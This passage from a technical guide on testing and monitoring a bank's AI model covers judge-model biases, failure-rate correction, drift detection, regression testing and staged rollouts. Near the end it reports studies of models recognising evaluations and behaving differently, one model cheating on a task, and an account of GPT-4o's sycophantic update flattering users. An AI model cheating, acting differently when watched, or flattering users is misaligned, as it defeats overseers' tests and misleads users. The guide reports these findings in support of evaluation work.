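When a judge compares two answers, the order in which it sees them can affect the verdict. The bank's pass-or-fail rule avoids this problem, but the bank would face it when comparing two versions of the assistant. The usual test is to have the judge compare every pair in both orders.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four older families of open-weight models as judges. Changing the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of pairs. Newer models generally do better. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs, with a reliability score of 0.992. A bank that tested only repeatability would have rated it among the best judges, but the model chose the answer in one position about 69 per cent of the time.

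Evidence on whether judges favour longer answers seems contradictory, but the studies tested different things. In Norman and colleagues' data, length had almost no correlation with the verdicts of any of the 21 judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) padded answers to almost three times their length without adding content. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the padded version 40 percentage points more often than the original, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the original. Unlike this padding, the extra length in ordinary answers often adds useful information.

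Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. On 30 pairs with the same content, four of the five judges chose the version with headings and bullet points 73 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for two human annotators. The bank can run a similar check by reformatting and padding a hundred answers that experts have already graded. The judge's verdicts should not change, because the facts in the answers are the same.

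### Judges that favour their own model

A model used as a judge can favour its own answers. A higher pass rate for those answers is weak evidence of bias, since they may simply be better, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models showed this bias, with or without a grading rule.

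Those rankings compare judges with one another, so they don't show which judge was right. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used tasks where software could determine the correct verdict. Its judges answered yes-or-no questions, like the bank's. On coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed work as failed work from an unrelated model. Even so, 97 per cent of its verdicts were correct overall. The effect was much weaker on a test of following simple instructions, where it was statistically significant for only two of twelve judges.

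A judge model can be biased toward other models in its own family. Awuni and colleagues never let a judge grade its own output, but judges still gave models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. Text from the same family was also more predictable to the judge, which may explain part of the difference.

Removing model names is easy but not enough to stop LLM judges from favouring their own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that this self-preference disappeared in blind grading when models assessed sets of story constraints, which have no writing style to recognise. Merely labelling a set as the judge's own work raised its score. However, Ansari and colleagues found self-preference in blind grading of ordinary prose, and revealing the names slightly reduced it.

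It is therefore sensible for the bank to choose a judge from a different supplier than the assistant's, and to recheck the judge's sensitivity and specificity if it switches the assistant to a new model. A panel of judges from several model families also helps, although in Pombal and colleagues' tests a majority vote reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Asking one judge several times is less useful. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that repeated votes add little when the errors are correlated.

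Even a judge with a fixed version can give a different verdict on the same answers when it is run again. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran GPT-4.1 twice on the same 500 pairs of answers at temperature zero. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed for 21.2 per cent of the prompts. The bank can use verdicts like these to estimate a failure rate, but a person should decide individual complaints.

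### Correcting the failure rate

The judge flagged 5 per cent of the bank's conversations, although experts found failures in only 2.6 per cent. The bank can recover the true rate from the flagged rate if it knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Flags come from two places, real failures that the judge catches and sound answers that it wrongly rejects:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

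Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If 5 per cent of conversations are flagged, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the corrected failure rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02/0.77, or about 2.6 per cent. For 100,000 conversations a day, the correction reduces the estimate from 5,000 failures to 2,600.

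Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. It works poorly when the denominator is close to zero, which means the judge is barely better than guessing. The margin of error can then grow sharply, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

For the bank, specificity matters most. Nearly all conversations are sound, so a small change in how often the judge rejects sound answers adds or removes many flags:

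| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate with 5% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 2.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 3.8% |
| 0.70 | 0.97 | 3.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 2.3% |

Specificity is also hard to measure to within a percentage point. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments from scientific reviews, using a specificity of 0.968. That figure comes from 94 pairs, of which GPT-5.4 got three wrong, so one more error would have lowered it by about one percentage point.

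*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error that includes the uncertainty about the judge's specificity. If the bank's experts grade 500 random conversations to measure the judge, and the judge then grades 1,000 others, the estimated failure rate is 2.6 per cent, plus or minus about 2.7 points. If the bank ignored the judge and counted the failures among the 500, the margin would be 1.4 points. Grading more conversations with the judge can't close the gap, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about specificity.

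Lee and colleagues found the same pattern as in the bank example when they tested seven judges on people's votes between chatbots. For all seven, human grading alone gave a more precise estimate than using the judge with the same number of human labels. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to be worth using as a judge.

The judge is more useful for tracking changes. Experts measure its errors once, and it can then grade thousands of conversations every day. If the bank's figure for the judge's specificity is slightly wrong, each day's estimate is off by a similar amount, so the bank can still see a rise. The judge also flags individual failures for staff to investigate.

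### Combining human and judge grades

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge's scores to make an estimate from a small human-graded sample more precise. Suppose experts grade 500 random conversations and find failures in 2.6 per cent. The judge flags 5.2 per cent of the same 500, so it overstates the rate by 2.6 percentage points. It flags 5.0 per cent of another 10,000 conversations. Subtracting the overstatement gives an estimated failure rate of 2.4 per cent.

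A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge's scores count:

estimate = human rate in the small sample + λ × (judge's rate in the large sample − judge's rate in the small sample)

At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the basic method. For a judge with the bank's error rates, the basic method has a margin of about 1.7 points, wider than the 1.4 points from experts alone, because the judge's errors add noise. The best λ, about 0.4, gives an estimate of 2.5 per cent with a margin of 1.2 points, which is as precise as using about 700 expert grades alone.

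The experts' sample must resemble current traffic. If the failure rate rises to 5 per cent, the judge flags about 6.9 per cent of conversations. If the bank reuses the 500 old grades, PPI++ with λ = 0.4 estimates a failure rate of only 3.3 per cent, because it still gives weight to the rate in those grades. The sensitivity-and-specificity formula gives 5 per cent. Lee and colleagues recommend that formula for this reason, though it assumes that the judge's error rates haven't changed. A new kind of question could change them even if the judge stays the same.

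According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most of these methods assume that earlier results don't influence which cases people grade next. So the bank shouldn't add its 300 suspicious conversations to the 500 random ones.

### When the judge changes

The judge is usually a rented model too, so its supplier can update it. Suppose an update lowers its specificity from 0.97 to 0.96 while the assistant's failure rate stays at 2 per cent. The judge now flags 5.5 per cent of conversations instead of 4.5 per cent. The bank's formula still uses the old specificity, so it gives a failure rate of 3.3 per cent. Staff might then roll back an assistant that has not got worse.

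*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared older and newer versions of LLM judges on 2,377 student essays. All five version changes shifted the average grade, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Repeating the grading made each judge's scores more stable but not more accurate.

The bank can keep a fixed set of old conversations with expert grades and have the current judge grade them regularly. Because the conversations don't change, any shift in the judge's grades comes from the judge and not the assistant. Each case should include the passages the assistant retrieved at the time, so that the expert's grade under the support rule stays correct after the bank changes a fee.

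| Flags on live conversations | Flags on the frozen set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More | Unchanged | The assistant got worse, or customers ask harder questions |
| More | More | The judge got stricter; the assistant may have changed too |
| Unchanged | More | A stricter judge is hiding an improvement |
| Unchanged | Fewer | A more lenient judge is hiding a decline |

The set has to be large enough to detect the change the bank cares about. If specificity falls from 0.97 to 0.96, a set with 1,000 sound answers produces ten extra flags, while a set with 100 produces only one. A small set is enough for large shifts. Regrading 20 essays detected four of Sunkavalli's five version changes, but detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays.

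Li turned this idea into an automatic rule. One monitor tracks live quality, and another tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the frozen human grades. If the gap monitor raises an alarm first, or soon after the quality monitor, the rule attributes the problem to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the problem to the system.

Li tested the rule on simulated streams of 1,200 items from two public datasets, one of assistant answers and one of summaries. When Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, the rule detected a judge change in all 60 runs on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second. It never attributed the change to the system, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the new judge was more lenient and the live monitor reacts only to falling scores.

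A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it did lower the live scores. With 200 frozen cases and a wait of up to 300 items between the two alarms, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in every run on the second. In half of these runs the system had also got worse, but the rule is not designed to identify both changes at once. After replacing or recalibrating the judge, the bank would have to check the assistant again.

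### Charting the daily failure rate

Suppose the bank's cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart for the daily failure rate has a baseline of 2.0 per cent, an allowance k of 0.5 percentage points and an alarm limit h of 2 points. A faulty edit to the system prompt raises the true rate to 3.5 per cent. Without noise, the chart's total rises from zero by 3.5 − 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.0 point a day. It equals the limit on the second day and sets off the alarm on the third, when it exceeds the limit.

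The bank grades 1,000 conversations a day, so its measurements are noisy. At a true rate of 3.5 per cent it expects 35 failures, but the standard deviation is about 6, and 29 or 41 would be unremarkable. Using the judge adds more noise. After the correction for its errors, the standard deviation rises from about 0.6 to nearly 1.0 percentage points. The following figures assume that conversations are independent and that the bank knows the judge's error rates exactly:

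| | Grader makes no errors | Judge, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm by the end of day 1 | 4% | 15% |
| Alarm by the end of day 2 | 47% | 52% |
| Alarm by the end of day 3 | 84% | 77% |
| Alarm by the end of day 4 | 96% | 89% |
| Average time between false alarms | Decades | About ten weeks |

The average delay is just under three days in both columns, so the judge's errors mainly cause more false alarms. Raising h to 3 points would reduce them to about one every nine months but add roughly a day to the delay. Because the judge is cheap to run, the bank could sensibly have it grade 4,000 conversations a day instead, which would make false alarms decades apart again.

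Real conversations aren't fully independent, so the bank should set its actual limits from the variation it has seen in ordinary weeks.

### Checking the results constantly

An ordinary significance test keeps its 5 per cent error rate only if the results are checked once, at a time chosen in advance. A team that watches a dashboard checks much more often and acts when the numbers seem bad. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulates this with six equally good models. With a single planned check, ordinary methods wrongly found a difference in under 4 per cent of runs. With 200 checks, they did so in 30 to 51 per cent of runs, compared with 1.6 per cent for a method designed for repeated checking.

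Li found the same problem when monitoring a judge. A standard test on a rolling window, rerun after each new result, raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of streams where nothing had changed.

Methods that remain valid under constant checking can work like a series of bets. The bank starts with one imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that its failure rate is still 2 per cent. If it suspects the rate has risen to 3.5 per cent, each failure multiplies its money by 0.035/0.02 = 1.75, and each sound answer multiplies it by 0.965/0.98, or about 0.985. If the rate is still 2 per cent, the bank expects to break even on each bet, since 0.02 × 1.75 + 0.98 × 0.985 ≈ 1.

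If the failure rate hasn't risen, the probability that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, however often the bank checks. This limit comes from Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes as the formal basis for this kind of monitoring. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore a reason to raise an alarm. If the failure rate is 3.5 per cent from the start, reaching 20 dollars takes about 700 graded conversations on average, less than a day's sample.

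If the assistant works well for a while first, the bank loses most of its money in those days. After ten of them, it would need about nine days at 3.5 per cent to recover and reach 20 dollars. Li's method limits such losses by betting less when past results show no sign of a change. A CUSUM chart deals with them by never letting its total fall below zero, but any chart that keeps restarting in this way will eventually give a false alarm. The bank can control the average time between false alarms. *Which Loans, Not How Many* applies betting methods to loan-risk models and guarantees an average of at least 20 months if the relationship it tracks doesn't change.

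Li also ran a calibrated Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of CUSUM, on the frozen-set data. It kept false alarms below 10 per cent but detected the more lenient Gemini judge in only 8 per cent of runs on the first dataset and 40 per cent on the second. The betting method detected it in at least 83 per cent of runs on both. These results favour sequential betting for detecting small changes in a judge, but the streams came from benchmark data, not a live service.

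Xie makes a broader case for sequential methods. Many statistical guarantees assume that the order of the cases doesn't matter. In a live service, customers react to earlier answers, help pages change and tools feed results back into the conversation, so Xie proposes guarantees that hold for the whole stream of interactions. The article contains no experiments, and it doesn't establish how to choose a score that captures harm to customers or whether the more complex methods it proposes would catch real faults sooner than a well-set CUSUM chart.

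Two further gaps affect the bank. Limiting false alarms does not show whether the judge's grades are right. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) also points out that earlier monitors of this kind are valid only for one fixed model, while operators keep changing theirs. It offers a method that covers such changes for one type of document-answering service. Xie advises suspending old calibration guarantees after an alarm and rebuilding them under the new conditions. For the bank, experts would need to grade a fresh sample before it relies on the judge's corrected failure rate again.

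## How is a generative system tested again after each change?

Because customers kept getting the old 60-day dispute limit, the bank deletes the outdated help page and adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to check the date of every page it uses. The line should prevent similar mistakes, but it could also make the assistant disregard old pages that are still correct. Staff therefore compare the changed system with the previous one before releasing the change to all customers.

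### What calls for a retest

The scorecard changes when analysts retrain or recalibrate it, or when somebody alters its data feed. That may happen once or twice a year, and the bank usually plans it. The assistant has at least seven parts that can change, some of them every week:

| Change | Example | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A new line about page dates | Answers on unrelated topics become vague |
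| Model version | The supplier's new release | Different refusals, formats or tool use |
| Settings | Less reasoning, to save money | More errors on complicated questions |
| Retrieved documents | A rewritten page on disputes | The search still prefers another page |
| Tools | A renamed field in the card-freezing tool | The assistant sends commands that fail |
| Filters | A stricter rule on account numbers | The filter blocks correct answers |
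| Serving software | The supplier moves to other hardware | Small shifts across all answers |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically rerunning a fixed set of tests after a change of supplier, model version, prompt template or search ranking, and after major updates to the documents. Smaller edits need fewer tests. For example, when staff correct one help page, they can rerun the questions that depend on it and a few dozen others. A new model or system prompt can affect any answer, so it needs the full set.

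Staff also have to know what each version contained, so the bank can give every combination of components and settings a release number. Release 73, for example, might consist of system prompt 42, filter policy 12, a dated model version, a temperature of 0.2, a snapshot of the help pages and the current tool definitions. If a release changes both the prompt and the model and the score drops, staff can't tell from the score which change caused it, so it's better to change one at a time.

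### Writing the test cases

A test case needs a message, its circumstances and a rule for passing. For the disputed payment, the message is the customer's question about the 64 dollars she paid on 2 March. The circumstances include the help pages and the date, 20 May. The answer passes if it gives the limit as 120 days and tells her she can still dispute the payment. The case has to include the date because after 30 June the correct answer would be that she is too late.

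The rule shouldn't demand particular wording, since a good answer can take many forms. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends looking for broken constraints instead, such as new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of sensitive data. Format is another constraint, which software can check easily. In a small manual comparison of Anthropic's Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one version wrote JavaScript when the task required Python, and another wrapped its output in extra metadata. The metadata could easily break a program that reads the output, even if a person might not mind it.

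Some test cases should come from live failures. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (Meng, 2026) describes a procedure in which staff record the failure, repair the smallest part of the system that could have caused it, and retest the original question along with similar questions and versions in other languages. They close the case after three consecutive passes if the repair hasn't caused related failures.

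Meng describes three passes as a compromise between cost and confidence. This standard is lenient for a system with random outputs, because a question that still fails 30 per cent of the time will pass three runs in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). The bank would need 29 passes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that a question fails less than one time in ten.

In April 2026 Meng tried part of the procedure on a digital receptionist in the lobby of an international financial institution. The pilot used 27 questions, each in Mandarin, Cantonese and English, and a model judge scored the 81 answers. The average score was 23.15 out of 24. But for five questions, the scores in the best and worst languages differed by at least three points, and for one of those by nine. The judge still gave its "excellent" risk label to three of the four answers that scored below 20. It also gave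 every answer full marks for consistency between languages, although it received only one language at a time.

The pilot tested one system on one model, with one answer to each question in each language, so random variation or judging errors could explain some of the gaps. Meng had not yet run the before-and-after test of repairs. The pilot illustrates well how an average hides individual failures, but it is no evidence that the procedure makes them rarer.

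### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the old release answers 80 per cent of test questions correctly, and the bank wants to notice if the new one manages only 77. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none, counting errors in both directions. It also wants 80 per cent power, which is the probability of detecting the fall if it is real. If each release answers its own random set of questions, the number of questions per release is:

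n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Chance alone produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors 5 per cent of the time. The 0.84 is the extra margin that lets 80 per cent of real falls clear this limit. The calculation goes as follows:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.160 + 0.177 = 0.337
- (0.80 − 0.77)² = 0.0009
- n = 7.84 × 0.337 / 0.0009 ≈ 2,900

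The bank can manage with far fewer if both releases answer the same questions. Most questions then cancel out, because both releases get them right or both get them wrong. Say the two disagree on 10 per cent of the questions. For the score to fall by three points, only the old release must be right on 6.5 per cent and only the new one on 3.5 per cent. Count each question as −1 if only the old release is right, +1 if only the new one is, and 0 otherwise. The variance of this count is about 0.10, which replaces 0.337 in the formula:

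n = 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0009 ≈ 870

With 870 questions, the bank can expect about 57 that only the old release gets right and 30 that only the new one gets right. McNemar's test, the usual test for such paired results, divides the difference between these two counts by the square root of their sum, which gives (57 − 30)/√87 = 2.9, well above 1.96.

The saving depends on how similar the releases are. If their answers were unrelated, they would differ on about 34 per cent of questions, and the bank would again need 2,900 questions. A new line in the system prompt will usually leave most answers unchanged, while a new model may change many more.

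The bank's nightly test has only 500 questions. At 10 per cent disagreement, it has 80 per cent power to detect a fall of four points, but only 56 per cent power to detect a fall of three. A result of "no significant change" is therefore only weak evidence against a small fall.

### Comparing groups of cases

In ordinary software, a failed test normally means that a change broke something, but the same release of a language model can pass a question today and fail it tomorrow. An overall score can hide a serious decline on one subject. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an argument by Ma and colleagues that testers should compare groups of related cases, each small enough that the model does uniformly well or badly within it.

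For example, 40 of the bank's 500 questions are about disputes. The old release gets 38 of them right, and the new one gets 28, all of which the old one also got right. If gains and losses were equally likely, ten changes would all go in the same direction about once in 500 comparisons. On the other 460 questions, the releases disagree 46 times, 23 in each direction. Across all 500, there are 33 losses and 23 gains. McNemar's test gives (33 − 23)/√56 = 1.3, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the overall comparison misses a fault that is obvious in the dispute questions.

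Checking more groups produces more false alarms. If the bank checks 12 topics at the 5 per cent level, it has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A simple remedy is to divide the 5 per cent by 12, which gives a threshold of about 0.4 per cent for each topic. The result for disputes, at 0.2 per cent, is still below that threshold.

### Repeated runs

Because answers vary, the bank may want to run each question several times. But ten runs of one question don't test as much as ten different questions would. If the assistant always gets the replacement fee wrong, the last nine runs only repeat the first result, and none of them test its answers about mortgages.

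Imagine 100 questions that the assistant answers ten times each. It always gets 70 of them right and 10 of them wrong, and it gets the other 20 right half the time. The average is 80 per cent. The variance between the questions' pass rates is 0.11, and the total variance is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, so the correlation ρ between two runs of the same question is 0.11/0.16 = 0.69. For n questions with k runs each, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative is:

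n × k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.69) ≈ 140

An analyst who treats the 1,000 answers as independent will report a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. The real margin is 6.6.

Repeats are more useful for comparing two releases on the same questions, because they average out random variation between runs. Suppose the three-point fall comes from 3 per cent of the questions, which go from always right to always wrong, while a fifth of all questions are answered right half the time in both releases. With one run per question, the bank needs about 1,100 questions to detect the fall. With ten runs, it needs about 340. Even unlimited runs would still require about 250, because the result depends on which questions are in the test. Ten runs also mean three times as many answers in total, but extra answers cost less than extra questions, which an expert has to write and check.

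Using different prompts also helps researchers detect changes in models. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, five prompts with ten runs each worked better than one prompt with 50 runs.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

System prompts tend to grow because staff add a line after each incident and are afraid to delete any. In an ablation, the bank removes one line, reruns the tests and restores the line before removing the next. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes ablations which showed that one instruction caused a 3 per cent drop, after a narrower set of tests had shown no loss.

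Testing a 40-line prompt by deleting one line at a time requires 40 comparisons, and at the 5 per cent significance level about two lines that have no effect will seem to matter by chance. The bank should confirm any surprising result on new questions. If two lines both tell the assistant to take fees only from the fee table, deleting either one changes nothing, so both seem unnecessary unless they are deleted together. Testing every pair would take another 780 comparisons.

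A line can seem useless because no test covers it. If no test message asks for another customer's balance, the instruction not to reveal other customers' balances won't affect the score, but the bank should still keep it.

Ablation results for one model may not hold for another. Anthropic has said it will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

### From replay to full release

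People write test questions based on what they think customers ask. Rao and colleagues point out that controlled tests can't reproduce the many ways people use a live system. The next step is to try the new release on real messages without showing customers its answers.

The simplest way to test a new release is to replay old conversations. The bank takes a random sample of last week's conversations, sends the customers' messages to the new release and grades both sets of answers by the same rule. This works well for the first message of each conversation, but the customer's later messages were replies to the old release. If the new release asks the man with the lost card for the name of his hotel, his next recorded message won't answer the question. Replay also requires the bank to have kept the text and to use the help pages from the day of each conversation.

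In shadow running, the new release gets a copy of each message as it arrives, much like a challenger scorecard. Staff can then see how it handles current questions and load. The bank pays for two answers to every message it copies. It also has to replace the tools with simulations, because otherwise the shadow release might freeze a customer's card. Neither method can show how customers would have reacted to the new answers.

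The bank needs a staged rollout for that. It might send 1 per cent of conversations to the new release, then 5, 25 and finally all of them. If the release contains a fault that spoils one answer in a hundred, the first stage exposes about 10 customers a day to it instead of 1,000. A stage this small is best at revealing obvious faults, such as blank answers or a broken tool. If the failure rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent, staff would see about 30 failures in 1,000 conversations instead of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

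Anthropic plans to use gradual rollouts, with soak periods, for changes that might make its models less capable. A soak period is a wait before the next stage, to allow time for problems that are slow to show up. If the assistant files disputes under the wrong category, for instance, the bank may not find out until the card network rejects them.

To measure a smaller difference, the bank runs a randomised comparison, assigning customers by chance to the old or new release and running both over the same days. Comparing this week with last week could mislead, because customers ask different questions around payday or during an outage. Giving the new release to employees or app users first could also mislead, since they may ask easier questions than everyone else. The bank should assign customers rather than single conversations, so that nobody switches releases halfway through a dispute. Its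 analysis then has to account for conversations from the same customer being related, like repeated runs of one question.

Detecting a rise in failures from 2 to 3 per cent takes about 3,800 independent conversations per release if the grader makes no errors. With a model judge that catches 80 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 3 per cent of sound answers, the flagged share rises only from 4.5 to 5.3 per cent. The bank then needs about 12,400 conversations per release, which takes two and a half days at 5,000 a day for each. A challenger scorecard would need a year for its loans to mature, so the generative system is easier to test in this respect. The result depends on the judge having the same error rates for both releases. A judge that favours long answers could score a new release higher just because its answers are longer.

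If the comparison goes badly, the bank rolls back, which means sending all conversations to the previous release. It should restore the prompt, settings, filters and tools together, since an old prompt may refer to a tool that no longer exists. It should keep the current help pages, because last month's snapshot could list outdated fees. A rollback can't undo what the assistant has already done, so staff still have to find the affected customers and correct their accounts.

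### Pinned versions and unannounced changes

A rollback works only if the old model is still available. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning the model version and rerunning the tests after even minor model updates. Pinning lets the bank choose when to switch versions, until the supplier withdraws the old one. The bank would be sensible to start testing the replacement well before that date, and to pin the model judge as well.

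Even a pinned model can start to behave differently. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that code from Claude Sonnet 4 for a database task passed every test one day and failed one the next day. The paper suggests that the supplier had changed its infrastructure, but a single failure could equally be random.

Better evidence comes from researchers who repeatedly send the same requests to a supplier's endpoint. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months, but the rate varied widely between suppliers. None of the changes occurred at the 19 OpenAI endpoints in the study, while endpoints run by Fireworks, another supplier, averaged more than two a year.

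Operators can monitor an endpoint by rerunning a fixed set of questions and comparing the scores. In the same study, researchers made small changes to five open-weight models and measured how well different methods distinguished the altered models from the originals. Rerunning 100 algebra questions gave an AUROC of 0.88 and cost $332 a year for hourly checks. Tracking the probabilities of a single token did slightly better, at 0.92, and cost 14 cents a year. Either cost is trivial for a bank with one assistant, but the difference matters more to researchers who want to monitor hundreds of endpoints.

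For suppliers that hide these probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* offers another method, which searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place at temperature zero. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the two answers disappears. In a similar test on altered models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.90 for about two dollars a year. The researchers also checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

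*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes a system that sends 800 short requests per check. When the researchers changed the model family, model version, serving software or number format, the next hourly check detected it. The system needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025, it flagged a change in a live service at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

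These studies show that the methods can detect changes, but not how many live changes they miss, because nobody has a complete list of what suppliers altered. The methods also can't show whether the answers got worse. The bank could run one of the cheap checks every hour, and run its full set of questions whenever that check raises an alarm. It would still run the full set every night, since the cheap check might miss a small change in behaviour.

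### When the tests themselves wear out

A test set needs maintenance. When the replacement fee rises from 10 to 12 dollars, correct answers will fail every case that still lists the old fee. Staff can link each case to the help page it is based on, so that an edit to the page prompts them to review the case.

The test set also becomes less useful as staff use it to make choices. If they try 20 equally good wordings of the system prompt, and any two disagree on 10 per cent of the 500 questions, the best will score almost two percentage points above the average by luck. If they keep tuning the prompt this way, the score will keep rising while customers notice no improvement. The bank should set aside some questions and use them only to check the final choice.

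Questions can leak into a model's training data as well. Suppliers train on text from the web, and some may also use their customers' traffic if the contract allows it. If the bank publishes its questions, a later model may have learned the answers. One warning sign is that a model does much better on the old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty.

Customers' needs change too. A test set from last year may contain nothing about a savings account that the bank launched in March. When Microsoft's engineers compared their Excel test set with live requests, they found a poor match. The bank can add a random sample of recent conversations every month and retire questions that customers no longer ask. It should report past failures separately, because those cases are deliberately unusual and their pass rate doesn't estimate live quality. Whenever the bank changes the set, it also needs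 to run the old and new versions on the same release. Otherwise, it could mistake the effect of harder questions for a decline in the assistant's quality.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Those that do may behave differently in live use, so their test scores are a less reliable guide to what customers will get. Live monitoring may not fully make up for this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening.

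*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The figures don't show whether test recognition made the choices better or worse.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but the same line barely affected the previous version. This was a quick experiment in a single artificial setting, and peralice calls the results tentative.

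In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar live situations. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect, but telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A model that guesses the wrong purpose may therefore fail a test of something it does properly in live use.

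The bank can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment to its test scores, but it can make the tests harder to recognise by using real customers' messages, the usual system prompt and realistic account data. It can also grade a sample of live conversations on the same topics and track the difference between the live and test pass rates, much as OpenAI has started to do for its safety tests. The problem is probably smaller for a question about card fees than for a test of whether an agent will ignore a warning, because a fee question looks much the same in a test as in live use.

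## What have failures in live services shown about detection?

A faulty release can pass its developer's tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of three periods when their live services got worse despite testing. The problems affected OpenAI's GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in April 2025, several of Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in March and April 2026.

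### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

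The update changed the model's weights. OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write responses, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

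Before the release, offline tests of maths, coding, chat quality and personality generally looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, a randomised comparison of the old and new versions, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing didn't explicitly identify sycophancy.

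OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake, because OpenAI put automated tests and A/B results ahead of its experts' judgment. In hindsight he is right, although a company would release very little if it stopped every update that somebody found slightly odd. The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because its measurements included thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning. A flattering model could therefore do well in both training and the test.

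OpenAI monitored usage, user feedback and internal signals for two days after the release. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. Engineers edited the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI gives no figure for the share of traffic affected, but the update probably reached nearly all GPT-4o conversations in ChatGPT.

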